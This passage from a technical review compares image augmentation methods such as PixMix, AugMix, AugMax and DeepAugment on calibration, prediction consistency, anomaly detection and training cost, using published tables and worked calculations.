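| Ordinary | 79.83 | 57.20 | 57.05 | 54.60 |
| 300 more epochs | 81.30 | 59.06 | 58.85 | 52.24 |
| ANT with speckle noise | 80.35 | 62.74 | 60.81 | 47.82 |

The second row is the fair baseline for ANT, because both continue training an already trained network. Over that baseline, ANT gains 3.7 points on all corruptions and 2.0 on those that are not noise. Adversarial augmentation can therefore help a transformer, which is mildly encouraging for AugMax.

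AugMax would need some redesign for vision transformers, however. DuBIN replaces batch normalization, but standard vision transformers use layer normalization, which does not average over a batch. The problem that DuBIN solves may be smaller in these models, or the adversarial weights may help as little as they did in convolutional networks without DuBIN. An experiment is needed to find out.

*How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) suggests that the JSD loss is worth trying on transformers. It compares augmentations on a small vision transformer, ViT-S, and a ResNet-50, using all 19 corruptions of ImageNet-C, including the four meant for tuning. Adding the JSD loss raised the transformer's accuracy on corrupted images by nearly five points in many cases, but its effect on the ResNet-50 was mixed. The best transformer was trained with both the loss and random style transfer, and it outperformed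 all the ResNet-50 models, including AugMix.

Omitting the JSD loss reduces PixMix's training compute, but it may hurt robustness more on a transformer than on a ResNet. Adding the loss would be a simple experiment, since it needs only a second mixed copy of each image.

### Large-scale pretraining

Pretraining on a very large collection of images changes the comparison again. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the ResNeXt-101 with Instagram pretraining, which used hashtags as labels, on renditions and difficult photographs. The table compares it with the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone:

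| Training | Clean error (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.7 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 47.9 | 11.5 |
| Instagram pretraining | 17.8 | 24.2 | 45.4 |

The augmented network does better than the pretrained one on ImageNet-C, but on renditions and difficult photographs, pretraining helps far more than any augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the pretrained network may already be familiar with the kind of pictures in ImageNet-R, because Instagram is full of drawings, toys and other renditions. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K lowered its error on renditions by only 1.1 points, which fits this explanation. Whether the network generalizes to cartoons or has simply seen many of them makes little difference to someone who wants a working classifier, but it matters a great deal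 to a researcher who wants to credit the training method.

The DeepAugment paper does not combine Instagram pretraining with augmentation in one network. The PixMix paper fine-tunes a pretrained ResNet-50, but its pretraining set was not that large. Neither tests the now common practice of fine-tuning a transformer pretrained on a huge set of web images. Those images may already include fog, noise and cartoons, in which case PixMix or DeepAugment would add less, and strong augmentation might even erase useful knowledge. The transformer experiments described above, from 2021 and 2022, do not show whether augmentation helps such a model. A team can test this by fine-tuning its model with and without the augmentation and comparing the two on a few thousand labelled pictures from the intended use.

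## Checking calibration and prediction consistency

A classifier can be accurate on corrupted photographs and still have confidence scores that don't match its accuracy, or change its prediction from one video frame to the next. PixMix does well on calibration, but its flip rate is much higher than that of AugMix with the JSD loss, at least on ImageNet.

### Calibration error on ImageNet and CIFAR

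Hendrycks and colleagues measured the RMS calibration error of ResNet-50 classifiers on clean ImageNet photographs and on three altered test sets. The figures are percentages, and lower is better:

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| AutoAugment | 3.6 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 12.6 |
| AugMix without JSD loss | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
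| Style transfer | 4.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR copy only | 4.5 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

PixMix roughly halves the calibration error of standard training on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it outperforms all methods on calibration, but AutoAugment matches it on clean images and style transfer is only 0.2 points behind on ImageNet-C. PixMix's large lead is on ImageNet-C̄, where several corruptions resemble the patterns it mixes into its training images. Its more general advantage is that it does well on all four test sets. Mixup, for example, does well on ImageNet-C but has more than twice the error of standard training on ImageNet-R.

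On CIFAR-100-C, PixMix lowers the calibration error from 31.2% to 8.1%, compared with 18.8% for AugMix without the JSD loss. On CIFAR-10-C, PixMix lowers it from 22.7% to 3.7%, an 84% reduction. In the AugMix paper, AugMix with the JSD loss lowered it from 27.6% to 8.7%, a 68% reduction, on a smaller Wide ResNet. PixMix is therefore probably better calibrated than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C even when AugMix uses the JSD loss.

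A second laboratory reproduced the ImageNet results fairly well. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers for 180 epochs and measured calibration errors of 7.2% on ImageNet-C and 12.3% on ImageNet-R with PixMix, compared with 12.0% and 19.9% with standard training. PixMix's lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C was 0.9 points, compared with 2.9 in the original paper.

The PixMix paper also measures calibration on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, where the error was 47% with standard training and 44% with PixMix. PixMix's confidence was therefore almost as misleading as that of standard training. ImageNet-A is an unusually harsh test for a ResNet-50, but the result shows that a low error on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee sensible confidence on difficult natural images.

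### Higher accuracy or lower confidence

An overconfident classifier can become better calibrated in two ways. It can report lower confidence, or it can be right more often at the same confidence. The published figures give some idea of which one happened. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS calibration error, so

$$\text{average confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{RMS calibration error}.$$

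If a classifier is overconfident by about the same amount at every confidence level, its average confidence is close to this limit. For the CIFAR-100-C results in the PixMix paper, the limits are:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Limit on average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.0 | 31.2 | 81.2 |
| Mixup | 52.0 | 13.0 | 65.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 49.7 | 13.8 | 63.5 |
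| AugMix without JSD loss | 64.6 | 18.8 | 83.4 |
| PixMix | 69.5 | 8.1 | 77.6 |

Mixup and Outlier Exposure (which trains a classifier to be uncertain on known outliers) hardly change accuracy, so their better calibration comes from lower confidence. PixMix's limit is only 3.6 points below that of standard training, while its accuracy is 19.5 points higher. Most of its calibration gain on corrupted images therefore seems to come from higher accuracy.

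The same is true on ImageNet-C̄, where accuracy rose by 16.7 points and calibration error fell by 14.9. On ImageNet-R, accuracy rose by only 3.7 points but calibration error fell by 8.7, so PixMix probably made the confidence levels themselves more realistic there.

### Does the gain survive temperature scaling?

Engineers can also improve calibration after training, without changing the augmentation. A classifier computes a score $z_c$ for every class and then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$ first:

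$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

The engineer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest classification loss on held-out labelled images. A value above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence and a value below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy and flip rate do not change.

Scaling can work very well on clean images. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) reports that it lowered the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix from 10.93% to 2.49% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.29% to 0.63% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the error was already low and fell only from 2.64% to 2.10%.

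PixMix's calibration advantage on clean images is small enough that scaling could remove it. Its calibration error on clean CIFAR-100 is 7.0%, compared with 14.6% for standard training, and the difference on clean ImageNet is two points. Scaling could also remove the advantages of IPMix, for which Huang and colleagues report a calibration error of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, and S²-FracMix, for which Islam and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 2.8%. We can't infer much from either figure about how the methods would compare after scaling.

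Temperature scaling does not always remove calibration differences between training methods. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) compares standard training with Mixup on data whose classes overlap. In one experiment, the standard network still had an expected calibration error of 22.6% after scaling, while the Mixup network had 7.1%. These networks were trained without the usual data augmentation and weight decay, so the difference may be smaller with them.

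Altered images cause a more basic problem, because the best temperature depends on the images. Suppose a two-class classifier has 90% confidence and 80% accuracy on clean photographs, but 85% confidence and 60% accuracy on foggy ones. With two classes, scaling divides the log-odds by $T$, so correcting the confidence on clean photographs takes a temperature of $\log 9 / \log 4 \approx 1.58$, while correcting it on foggy ones takes 4.28.

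| Photographs | Accuracy (%) | Confidence, unscaled (%) | Confidence at $T = 1.58$ (%) | Confidence at $T = 4.28$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 90 | 80 | 63 |
| Foggy | 60 | 85 | 75 | 60 |

The temperature fitted on clean photographs leaves the classifier 15 points overconfident in fog, and the one fitted on fog makes it 17 points underconfident on clean photographs, so no single temperature suits both. Stronger corruption widens the difference between the two temperatures because it tends to make models more overconfident, as *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports for CIFAR-10-C.

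A temperature tuned on clean images can even do harm. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), temperatures tuned on ImageNet made an ordinary ResNet worse on ImageNet-C and made every tested model worse on ImageNet-A. Only ensembles of more than three networks improved on ImageNet-C. This can happen, for example, when a classifier is slightly underconfident on clean images. The tuned temperature is then below 1, which also raises confidence on corrupted images, where the classifier is already overconfident.

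The PixMix paper reports no results after temperature scaling, so we can only infer how much of the calibration gain would remain. There is good reason to expect that much of it would on corrupted images, because a temperature fitted on clean images works best when accuracy doesn't fall much under corruption. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with standard training falls from 78.7% on clean images to 50.0% on corrupted ones, and calibration error rises by 16.6 points. With PixMix, accuracy falls only from 79.7% to 69.5%, and calibration error rises by 1.1 points.

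Even if temperature scaling cut the standard network's calibration error on corrupted images by 14.6 points, the network's entire error on clean images, the remaining error would be 16.6%, about twice PixMix's without scaling. This is a rough estimate, because calibration errors can't simply be subtracted, but it suggests that temperature scaling, which takes almost no compute, is useful for clean images and PixMix for corrupted ones.

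Anyone who has both networks could test this directly with little computation. They would fit a temperature for each network on the same held-out clean images, measure the calibration of both on the 15 test corruptions, and then repeat the fit on the four extra tuning corruptions. The second fit would show whether a standard network can match the other's calibration when the engineer has some corrupted images to tune on.

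### Flip rate and the JSD loss

PixMix is much less impressive on prediction consistency. Its flip rate on ImageNet-P is 51.1, compared with 52.7 for AugMix without the JSD loss and 58.0 for standard training. It also has a small lead on a measure that tracks changes in the five most likely classes instead of the top one, with 69.1 against 70.9 for AugMix and 78.4 for standard training.

In the AugMix paper, AugMix with the JSD loss reached a flip rate of 37.4, compared with 57.2 for standard training. The PixMix paper reports a similar 58.0 for standard training, so the two sets of results are reasonably comparable. PixMix lowers the flip rate by 6.9 points from its baseline, AugMix without the JSD loss by 5.3, and AugMix with it by 19.8.

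The two AugMix networks also differ in their training schedules. The ablation in the AugMix paper covers only corruption error, so it doesn't show how much of the 15-point difference in flip rate is due to the loss. But the loss is the most likely cause, because it penalizes almost exactly what the flip rate measures.

For small differences between predictions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is approximately

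$$\text{JS} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{\text{Var}(p_c)}{M_c},$$

where $\text{Var}(p_c)$ is the variance of the probability of class $c$ over the three versions of the image and $M_c$ is its average. In the earlier two-class example, the first class had probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The variance is 0.08 for each class, and the formula gives 0.19, the same as the exact calculation. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps the probabilities from moving around when the picture changes.

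A prediction flips when another class becomes more probable than the predicted one. If a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.6 to dog and 0.4 to cat, its prediction flips once the dog probability drops by more than 0.1. A classifier whose probabilities typically move by 0.15 between similar frames will often flip on such an image, while one whose probabilities move by 0.05 won't.

The ordinary classification loss pushes each version of an image towards the right label separately, so the versions agree only to the extent that this succeeds. The JSD term compares the versions directly and is zero whenever the classifier gives them all the same probabilities, even if they all point to the wrong class. The flip rate doesn't depend on correctness either. This could explain why the JSD term seems to help consistency more than accuracy on corrupted images. Adding it makes AugMix's gain in flip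 rate almost four times as large, but its gain in mCE only 1.7 times as large.

Overlap between AugMix's training operations and the ImageNet-P perturbations isn't the main reason for the gain. AugMix's operations include rotation and translation, which are also two of the ten ImageNet-P perturbations. The flip rate fell from 53 to 32 on rotation and from 43 to 25 on translation, but it fell just as much, by 20 points on average, on the six perturbations that involve noise, blur, snow or brightness.

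The difference between the methods is smaller on CIFAR. On CIFAR-10-P, PixMix and AugMix without the JSD loss both change their prediction between neighbouring frames 1.7% of the time, half the rate of standard training. The AugMix paper reports 1.6% with the loss. On CIFAR-100-P, the rate is 5.7% for PixMix and 6.5% for AugMix without the loss. The PixMix paper doesn't test PixMix with a consistency loss. For a video application on larger images, present evidence favours AugMix with the JSD loss.

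### Is PixMix the steadiest method apart from noise?

In the appendix of the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compare several methods that train on noise or adversarial changes. They note that adversarial noise training (ANT) and speckle noise do well on ImageNet-P overall, but mostly because of their results on the two noise perturbations. On the other eight perturbations, they write, PixMix "exhibits the least volatility in predictions out of all the methods considered".

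The accompanying table gives flip rates for each perturbation but has no row for PixMix. The claim can still be checked from PixMix's average of 51.1. Ten perturbations with that average add up to 511. If PixMix were steadier than another method on the eight non-noise perturbations, its sum over those eight would have to be below the other method's sum, and the rest of the 511 would have to come from the two noise perturbations. For EDSR, the eight rates are

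$$48 + 56 + 46 + 56 + 38 + 44 + 44 + 43 = 375,$$

so PixMix's two noise rates would have to add up to more than $511 - 375 = 136$, an average above 68. The same calculation for each method gives:

| Training | Flip rate, all ten | Flip rate, eight non-noise | Noise flip rate PixMix would have to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 51.2 | 55.8 | 32.5 |
| Noise2Net | 51.5 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| ANT | 48.0 | 50.4 | 54 |
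| EDSR | 44.6 | 46.9 | 68 |
| Adversarial, limit on each pixel | 38.5 | 35.6 | 113 |
| Adversarial, limit on total change | 29.2 | 29.8 | 136.5 |

Standard training has an average flip rate of 58.5 on the two noise perturbations. PixMix's would need to be about ten points higher for it to beat EDSR's average of 46.9 on the other eight perturbations. That is very unlikely, since PixMix greatly improves accuracy on noisy images. Even if its noise flip rate were as high as that of standard training, its average on the other eight would be about 49, still above EDSR's. The table entries are rounded, but rounding could shift these thresholds by only about two points.

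The claim could be true against speckle noise, Noise2Net and ANT. It may also have been meant to exclude the adversarially trained networks, which have clean errors of 45.5% and 37.2% and whose predictions are stable partly because they respond less to the image. Even so, one of them flips more often than the standard classifier on brightness changes (80 against 62). Neither point accounts for EDSR, whose clean error is slightly lower than standard training's. AugMix with the JSD loss isn't in the table, but its own paper reports a non-noise average of 35.8.

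The broader point about noise training is sound. Training with speckle noise lowers the flip rate by 25.5 points on the noise perturbations but by only 2 on the rest. EDSR lowers it by 22.5 points on noise, but also by 11 on the rest.

### AugMax and the combination with DeepAugment

The AugMax paper reports neither calibration error nor flip rate. AugMax trains with a heavily weighted JSD loss, so its flip rate is probably low, perhaps close to AugMix's 37.4.

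Huang and colleagues later got very different results. Their ResNet-50 trained with AugMax has a flip rate of 54.6 on ImageNet-P, compared with 57.7 for standard training, 52.3 for AugMix and 50.8 for PixMix. Its calibration error is 8.8% on ImageNet-C and 12.1% on ImageNet-R, compared with 8.1% and 13.1% for AugMix. On these figures, AugMax is no better calibrated than AugMix overall, and its predictions are slightly less consistent.

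These results may not describe AugMax as designed, because the AugMix results in the same table look like AugMix without the JSD loss. AugMix's flip rate of 52.3 is close to the 52.7 in the PixMix paper, and its error on renditions is 61.8%, compared with 61.7% without the loss and 58.9% with it. If Huang and colleagues also left the loss out of AugMax, they removed the part most likely to make its predictions consistent. Wang and colleagues have released pretrained AugMax models, so anyone considering the method can measure its flip rate and calibration without training a network.

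The tables in the PixMix paper and in Huang and colleagues' paper don't give calibration error or flip rate for DeepAugment combined with AugMix. The closest evidence is the results for the EDSR half of DeepAugment. Its flip rate is 6.5 points lower than PixMix's, but its calibration error is higher on all four ImageNet test sets, by 0.9 points on clean images and by almost 10 on ImageNet-C̄. Adding AugMix with the JSD loss would probably lower the flip rate further.

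Calibration is harder to predict. The combination is much more accurate than PixMix on ImageNet-C, which reduces overconfidence if confidence stays the same. A team that chooses the combination for its corruption score should measure its calibration on altered images before relying on its confidence.

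## Checking anomaly detection

A classifier assigns one of its classes to every picture, so one trained on dogs and trucks will call a spoon a dog or a truck. An anomaly detector tries to flag pictures that belong to none of the classes, so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. The simplest detector flags pictures whose highest class probability is low, which works only if the classifier is less confident about strange pictures than about familiar ones.

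Hendrycks and colleagues report these average AUROC figures over their seven sets of anomalies, in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| Mixup | 88.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 92.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| AugMix without JSD loss | 89.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| Style transfer | – | – | 84.8 |
| PixMix | 97.0 | 89.3 | 85.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.4 | 90.3 | – |

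Outlier Exposure was the best available method, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. It trains the classifier to be uncertain about a large collection of outliers, ideally giving every class the same probability. For CIFAR, the outliers are 300,000 random photographs from the web. PixMix comes within 1.4 points of Outlier Exposure without training on any outliers. On ImageNet, PixMix is 6.0 points better than standard training but only 0.9 better than style transfer.

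### What the average hides

The PixMix paper gives results for each set of anomalies in only one experiment. It starts from a ResNet-18 already trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and fine-tunes it for 10 epochs with PixMix or Outlier Exposure. The figures are AUROC in percent, and the last two rows are averages over subsets of the seven sets:

| Anomalies | Standard | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
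|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Places69 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| All seven | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Three synthetic sets | 53.9 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Four sets of real images | 71.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 |

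Over all seven sets, PixMix averages 87.6, which is 23.4 points better than standard training (64.2) and 1.6 points worse than Outlier Exposure. Over the four sets of real images, it averages (80.3 + 99.5 + 71.5 + 62.3)/4 = 78.4, which is 6.5 points better than standard training and about 7 points worse than Outlier Exposure. The three synthetic sets account for 84% of PixMix's total gain over standard training.

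Someone who expects unfamiliar objects or places should therefore expect the smaller gain. Places69, whose 69 kinds of scene are not in Places365, is the closest of the seven to the training data, and neither method improves much on the standard classifier there. PixMix helps much more when a broken sensor produces noise or meaningless patterns. The standard classifier's AUROC on blobs and Rademacher noise is below 50%, so it is usually more confident about these patterns than about real scenes.

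The CIFAR and ImageNet averages include the same three synthetic sets. If PixMix also scored 100% on them, its average over the four sets of real images would be 81.3% on CIFAR-100 and 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 89.3% and 85.7% over all seven sets in the first table.

The results also depend on the choice of measure. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives more weight to whether the flagged pictures are really anomalous. On this measure, PixMix beats Outlier Exposure on Places365 by 76.2 to 66.9, but loses over the four sets of real images by 58.4 to 67.6.

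Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *OpenOOD v1.5* that Outlier Exposure helps mainly when the training outliers resemble the anomalies in the test. They compared about 40 detection methods using the same code and data, and separated near-class anomalies, which are hard to tell from the training classes, from easier far-class ones. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on near-class anomalies and from 77.8% to 81.4% on far-class ones. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised AUROC by 1.5 points on near-class anomalies and lowered it by 1.1 on far-class ones. Outlier Exposure suits someone who can collect examples of the anomalies they expect.

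### Why fractal blends do not make anomalies look familiar

PixMix makes strange pictures look less normal to the model, although training on fractal blends under their original labels might be expected to do the reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result surprising and do not offer a tested mechanism for it.

One possible explanation is that PixMix chooses the fractal without regard to the label. If $z$ is the mixing picture and $y$ the class, then

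$$P(y \mid z) = P(y) = \tfrac{1}{K}$$

for $K$ equally common classes. The fractal gives no information about the class, so a classifier that learns this will rely on the photograph and ignore the pattern. A picture that contains only a pattern then gives it no reason to prefer any class, and its confidence should be low. A direct test would be to show the trained classifier unmixed fractals and measure its confidence.

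Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not test, a related explanation for augmentation in general. Classifiers learn to associate fragile cues, such as fine high-frequency patterns, with a class, and anomalies that contain the same cues can then produce high confidence. Training on varied images would make classifiers rely less on these cues.

The published experiments do test some other explanations:

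- **Knowledge from stronger networks.** The mixing set with visualizations from a ResNet only, which made this explanation unlikely for corruption robustness, also gives an AUROC of 85.1% on ImageNet, close to the 85.7% of the full set.
- **Better accuracy.** CutMix and PixMix have the same clean error on CIFAR-100, 20.3%, but their AUROC is 74.4% and 89.3%.
- **The mixing set.** On CIFAR-100, mixing in only pictures from the mixing set gives an AUROC of 89.7%, slightly above full PixMix, so these pictures are enough for the whole gain. Mixing in only altered copies of the photograph gives 86.5%, which is 8.8 of PixMix's 11.6 points, so much of the gain is also possible without them.

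The type of picture also matters. The five alternative mixing sets score between 81.8% and 86.2%, all below the result without outside pictures. FractalDB scores 82.5%, compared with 88.9% for fractal art. The 300,000 photographs from Outlier Exposure score 86.2% as a mixing set. They help far more when the classifier is trained to be uncertain about them than when they are blended into labelled images.

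### DeepAugment and Noise2Net

The PixMix paper tests only the half of DeepAugment that uses EDSR, the image-enlarging network. That half lowers AUROC on ImageNet from 79.7% to 71.7%, although it improves corruption robustness about as much as PixMix. Noise2Net, which distorts images with small random networks, raises AUROC to 84.8%. Making training images noisier or more distorted can therefore either help or hurt anomaly detection.

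The paper does not break the EDSR result down by type of anomaly. An eight-point drop in the average over seven sets is 56 points in total. If the three synthetic sets accounted for all of it, each would drop by about 19 points, and detection of real images would be unaffected. Independent tests of the complete DeepAugment method, which use mostly or only real images, show no drop of this size.

### Independent tests with several detectors

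Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, using publicly available trained networks where possible. Their near-class anomalies come from two collections of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their far-class anomalies are photographs of plants, textures and assorted web images. None of the sets is synthetic. The table gives AUROC in percent, first for near-class and then for far-class anomalies. Besides the detector that uses the highest probability, it includes two that adjust the network's internal signals before scoring. ReAct clips unusually strong signals, and ASH removes many signals and rescales the rest.

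| Training | Highest probability | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 / 85.2 | 77.4 / 93.7 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| PixMix | 76.9 / 85.6 | 79.1 / 91.6 | 78.9 / 92.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5 / 86.7 | 79.9 / 93.7 | 82.2 / 96.1 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 / 86.3 | 78.4 / 92.1 | 79.1 / 93.9 |

PixMix gains less than one point with the simplest detector, compared with 6.0 in its own paper. The clean accuracies match, so this is probably the same PixMix network, and the difference comes mainly from the choice of anomalies. With ReAct and ASH, PixMix helps on near-class anomalies but loses 2.1 and 3.6 points on far-class ones.

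AugMix beats PixMix in all six comparisons. AugMix's clean accuracy of 77.6% matches the result in the AugMix paper, so Zhang and colleagues probably used a network trained with the JSD loss. The PixMix paper reports a 1.5-point lead over AugMix trained without that loss.

Each of these networks was trained only once, so differences below a point may be due to chance. On the 200-class subset, where Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs, PixMix with the simplest detector scored 1.2 points below standard training on near-class anomalies and the same on far-class ones.

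Changing the detector can matter much more than changing the augmentation. On far-class anomalies, scoring with ASH instead of the highest probability raises the standard network's AUROC by 10.5 points, with no retraining.

### When normal images are corrupted too

A robust detector should not flag a blurry dog as an unknown object. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to the normal set. SHE, the second detector in this table, compares a picture's internal features with patterns stored from the training images:

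| Training | Highest probability, near / far | SHE, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.8 / 72.3 | 61.2 / 83.0 |
| PixMix | 62.5 / 73.5 | 65.0 / 77.0 |
| AugMix | 63.1 / 74.6 | 69.7 / 83.1 |
| DeepAugment | 63.5 / 75.4 | 68.3 / 78.9 |

When the detector scores images by their highest class probability, near-class AUROC falls by 15 points for the standard network, and the augmentations recover at most 2.7 of those points. Better accuracy on corrupted images does not stop a detector from treating those images as anomalies. A team that expects both corrupted images and true anomalies should include corrupted normal images when it sets the threshold, or it will get many false alarms.

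### Near-class anomalies on CIFAR

PixMix did better in an earlier version of the benchmark. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *OpenOOD* that it was the best method for near-class anomalies on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 93.1%. Hendrycks also co-authored that paper, so it is not fully independent. According to Zhang and colleagues, the earlier version used only one training run per method and let the classes of the training outliers overlap with those of the test anomalies. The overlap would have favoured Outlier Exposure, not PixMix. The newer version tests augmentations only on ImageNet and its subset, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the CIFAR-10 result.

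### Results from 2026

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks, using eight sets of anomalies. Two of the sets contain handwritten digits or clothing icons, and one consists of synthetic test patterns. The supplement lists a mean AUROC for each network. The baseline here is a network from the paper's adversarial-training series with an attack size of zero, which amounts to standard training.

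| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.9 | 88.6 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4 | 88.1 |
| DeepAugment | 76.8 | 88.0 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2 | 87.3 |

AugMix is again ahead, and PixMix is slightly worse than standard training. The differences are small compared with the spread of 9 to 11 points that the supplement gives for each mean. Training PixMix for longer improved accuracy but not detection. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' general finding that detection improves with accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50 and then declines slightly.

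They also measured how much the simplest detector confuses a classifier's mistakes with anomalies. On average, its AUROC is 90.7% when the classifier gets the normal images right and 67.7% when it gets them wrong, a gap of 23 points. PixMix lowers the error rate on clean ImageNet images by 1.3 points, which should raise AUROC by about 0.013 × 23 = 0.3 points. That could account for much of the small gain in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but not for the 6.0-point gain in the PixMix paper.

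The combination of training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor alone. Krumpl and colleagues argue that detectors such as ReAct depend on signal patterns that are typical of standard training and that other training methods change. This is consistent with PixMix's worse results with ReAct and ASH. For networks trained in unusual ways, they recommend detectors that use distances between internal features or statistics of those features. Examples are KNN, which compares an image with its nearest training images, and GRAM.

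GRAM's performance also depends a lot on the implementation. It ranked second overall in the study by Krumpl and colleagues, who used a version that follows the original method more closely, but it was one of the weakest detectors in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

None of these comparisons includes AugMax. We can't infer its effect on anomaly detection from AugMix's results, because AugMax also changes the normalization layers, which changes the internal signals that many detectors use.

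## Counting the cost of training

Robust training can put extra load on the CPU, which loads and alters the images, the GPU, which runs the network, and the disk. PixMix, AugMix, AugMax and DeepAugment use these differently, so the least demanding method depends partly on a team's hardware. The extra load comes only in training, because none of the methods adds network passes when the finished classifier makes predictions.

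### What each method adds

The table shows the work for one training photograph in one epoch. The operation counts are averages, and a network pass means one forward and one backward pass for one image.

| Training | Simple operations | Network passes | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 1 | None |
| PixMix | 1.5 | 1 | 18,930 pictures |
| AugMix without JSD loss | 6 | 1 | None |
| AugMix | 12 | 3 | None |
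| AugMax | 6 to 12 | 3, plus up to 5 or 10 for the search | None |
| DeepAugment | 0 | 3 | Two copies of the training set |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 36 | 9 | Two copies of the training set |

AugMix applies up to nine operations to make one mixture. With the JSD loss, the network has to store its activations for all three versions of a photograph until the backward pass, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues put memory use per batch at three times as much or more. A batch of 512 photographs, the size they used for PixMix on ImageNet, would become 1,536 images.

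A team without that much memory can process the batch in smaller groups and add up the gradients before each update. This works with the JSD loss because it only compares versions of the same photograph, but batch normalization then computes its statistics from fewer images. Using fewer versions also saves memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues report in the AugMix paper that comparing the original with a single mixture works less well than using two. Adding a third brings only a marginal gain.

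PixMix sends one image per photograph through the network, so it needs no more GPU memory than standard training. It also reads a picture from the mixing set for each photograph. The set takes little disk space because it has only 1.5% as many pictures as ImageNet has training photographs, but reading and decoding a second file each time can slow the CPU. Keeping the pictures in memory avoids this. The whole set takes about 3.7 GB at 256 by 256 pixels and three bytes per pixel, or 58 MB at CIFAR's size.

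AugMax trains on three versions of each photograph, as AugMix does, but each move of its search for the worst mixing weights needs another network pass. One photograph can take eight passes instead of three with a limit of five moves, and 13 with a limit of ten. The search blends the same three chain images at every move, so it does not repeat the image operations. It also handles one version at a time and can discard the signals afterwards, so its peak memory should be close to AugMix's.

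### Measured times for AugMax

Wang and colleagues timed a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with a single NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The hours below multiply their seconds per epoch by the 90 epochs they used for training:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Hours for 90 epochs | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,669 | 67 | 87.5 |
| AugMix | 3,622 | 91 | 83.1 |
| AugMax | 5,264 | 132 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial training | 37,162 | 929 | – |

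AugMix adds about 24 hours of training and lowers mCE by 4.4 points. AugMax adds another 41 hours and lowers it by a further 0.5 points. In the 132 hours that AugMax takes, a team could train AugMix for 131 epochs, so a fair comparison would set AugMax against an AugMix run of that length. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix for 180 epochs in the original paper, which suggests that it can benefit from longer training.

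These sums come from one small network on one GPU, with one training run per method. The timing is for "AugMax" while the mCE is for AugMax with DuBIN, so the hours may not include the extra time the DuBIN layer takes. On CIFAR, Wang and colleagues trained every network for 200 epochs, while the PixMix paper used 100.

Two settings affect how much computation the search takes, and the choices that take less give about the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, a limit of five moves gave 90.49% accuracy and a limit of ten gave 90.67%, a difference about the size of the variation between training runs (0.16 points). Stopping at the first misclassification gave 90.67%, while continuing until the second or third gave 90.38% and 90.21%.

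### Why the ratios will differ on other machines

AugMix took only 1.36 times as long as standard training in these measurements, although it sends three times as many images through the network. The GPU probably spent much of the standard run waiting for images. Standard training processed 480 photographs per second. AugMix processed 354, which is 1,061 images per second if the run included the JSD loss. If so, the GPU was working at no more than 45% of its capacity during standard training.

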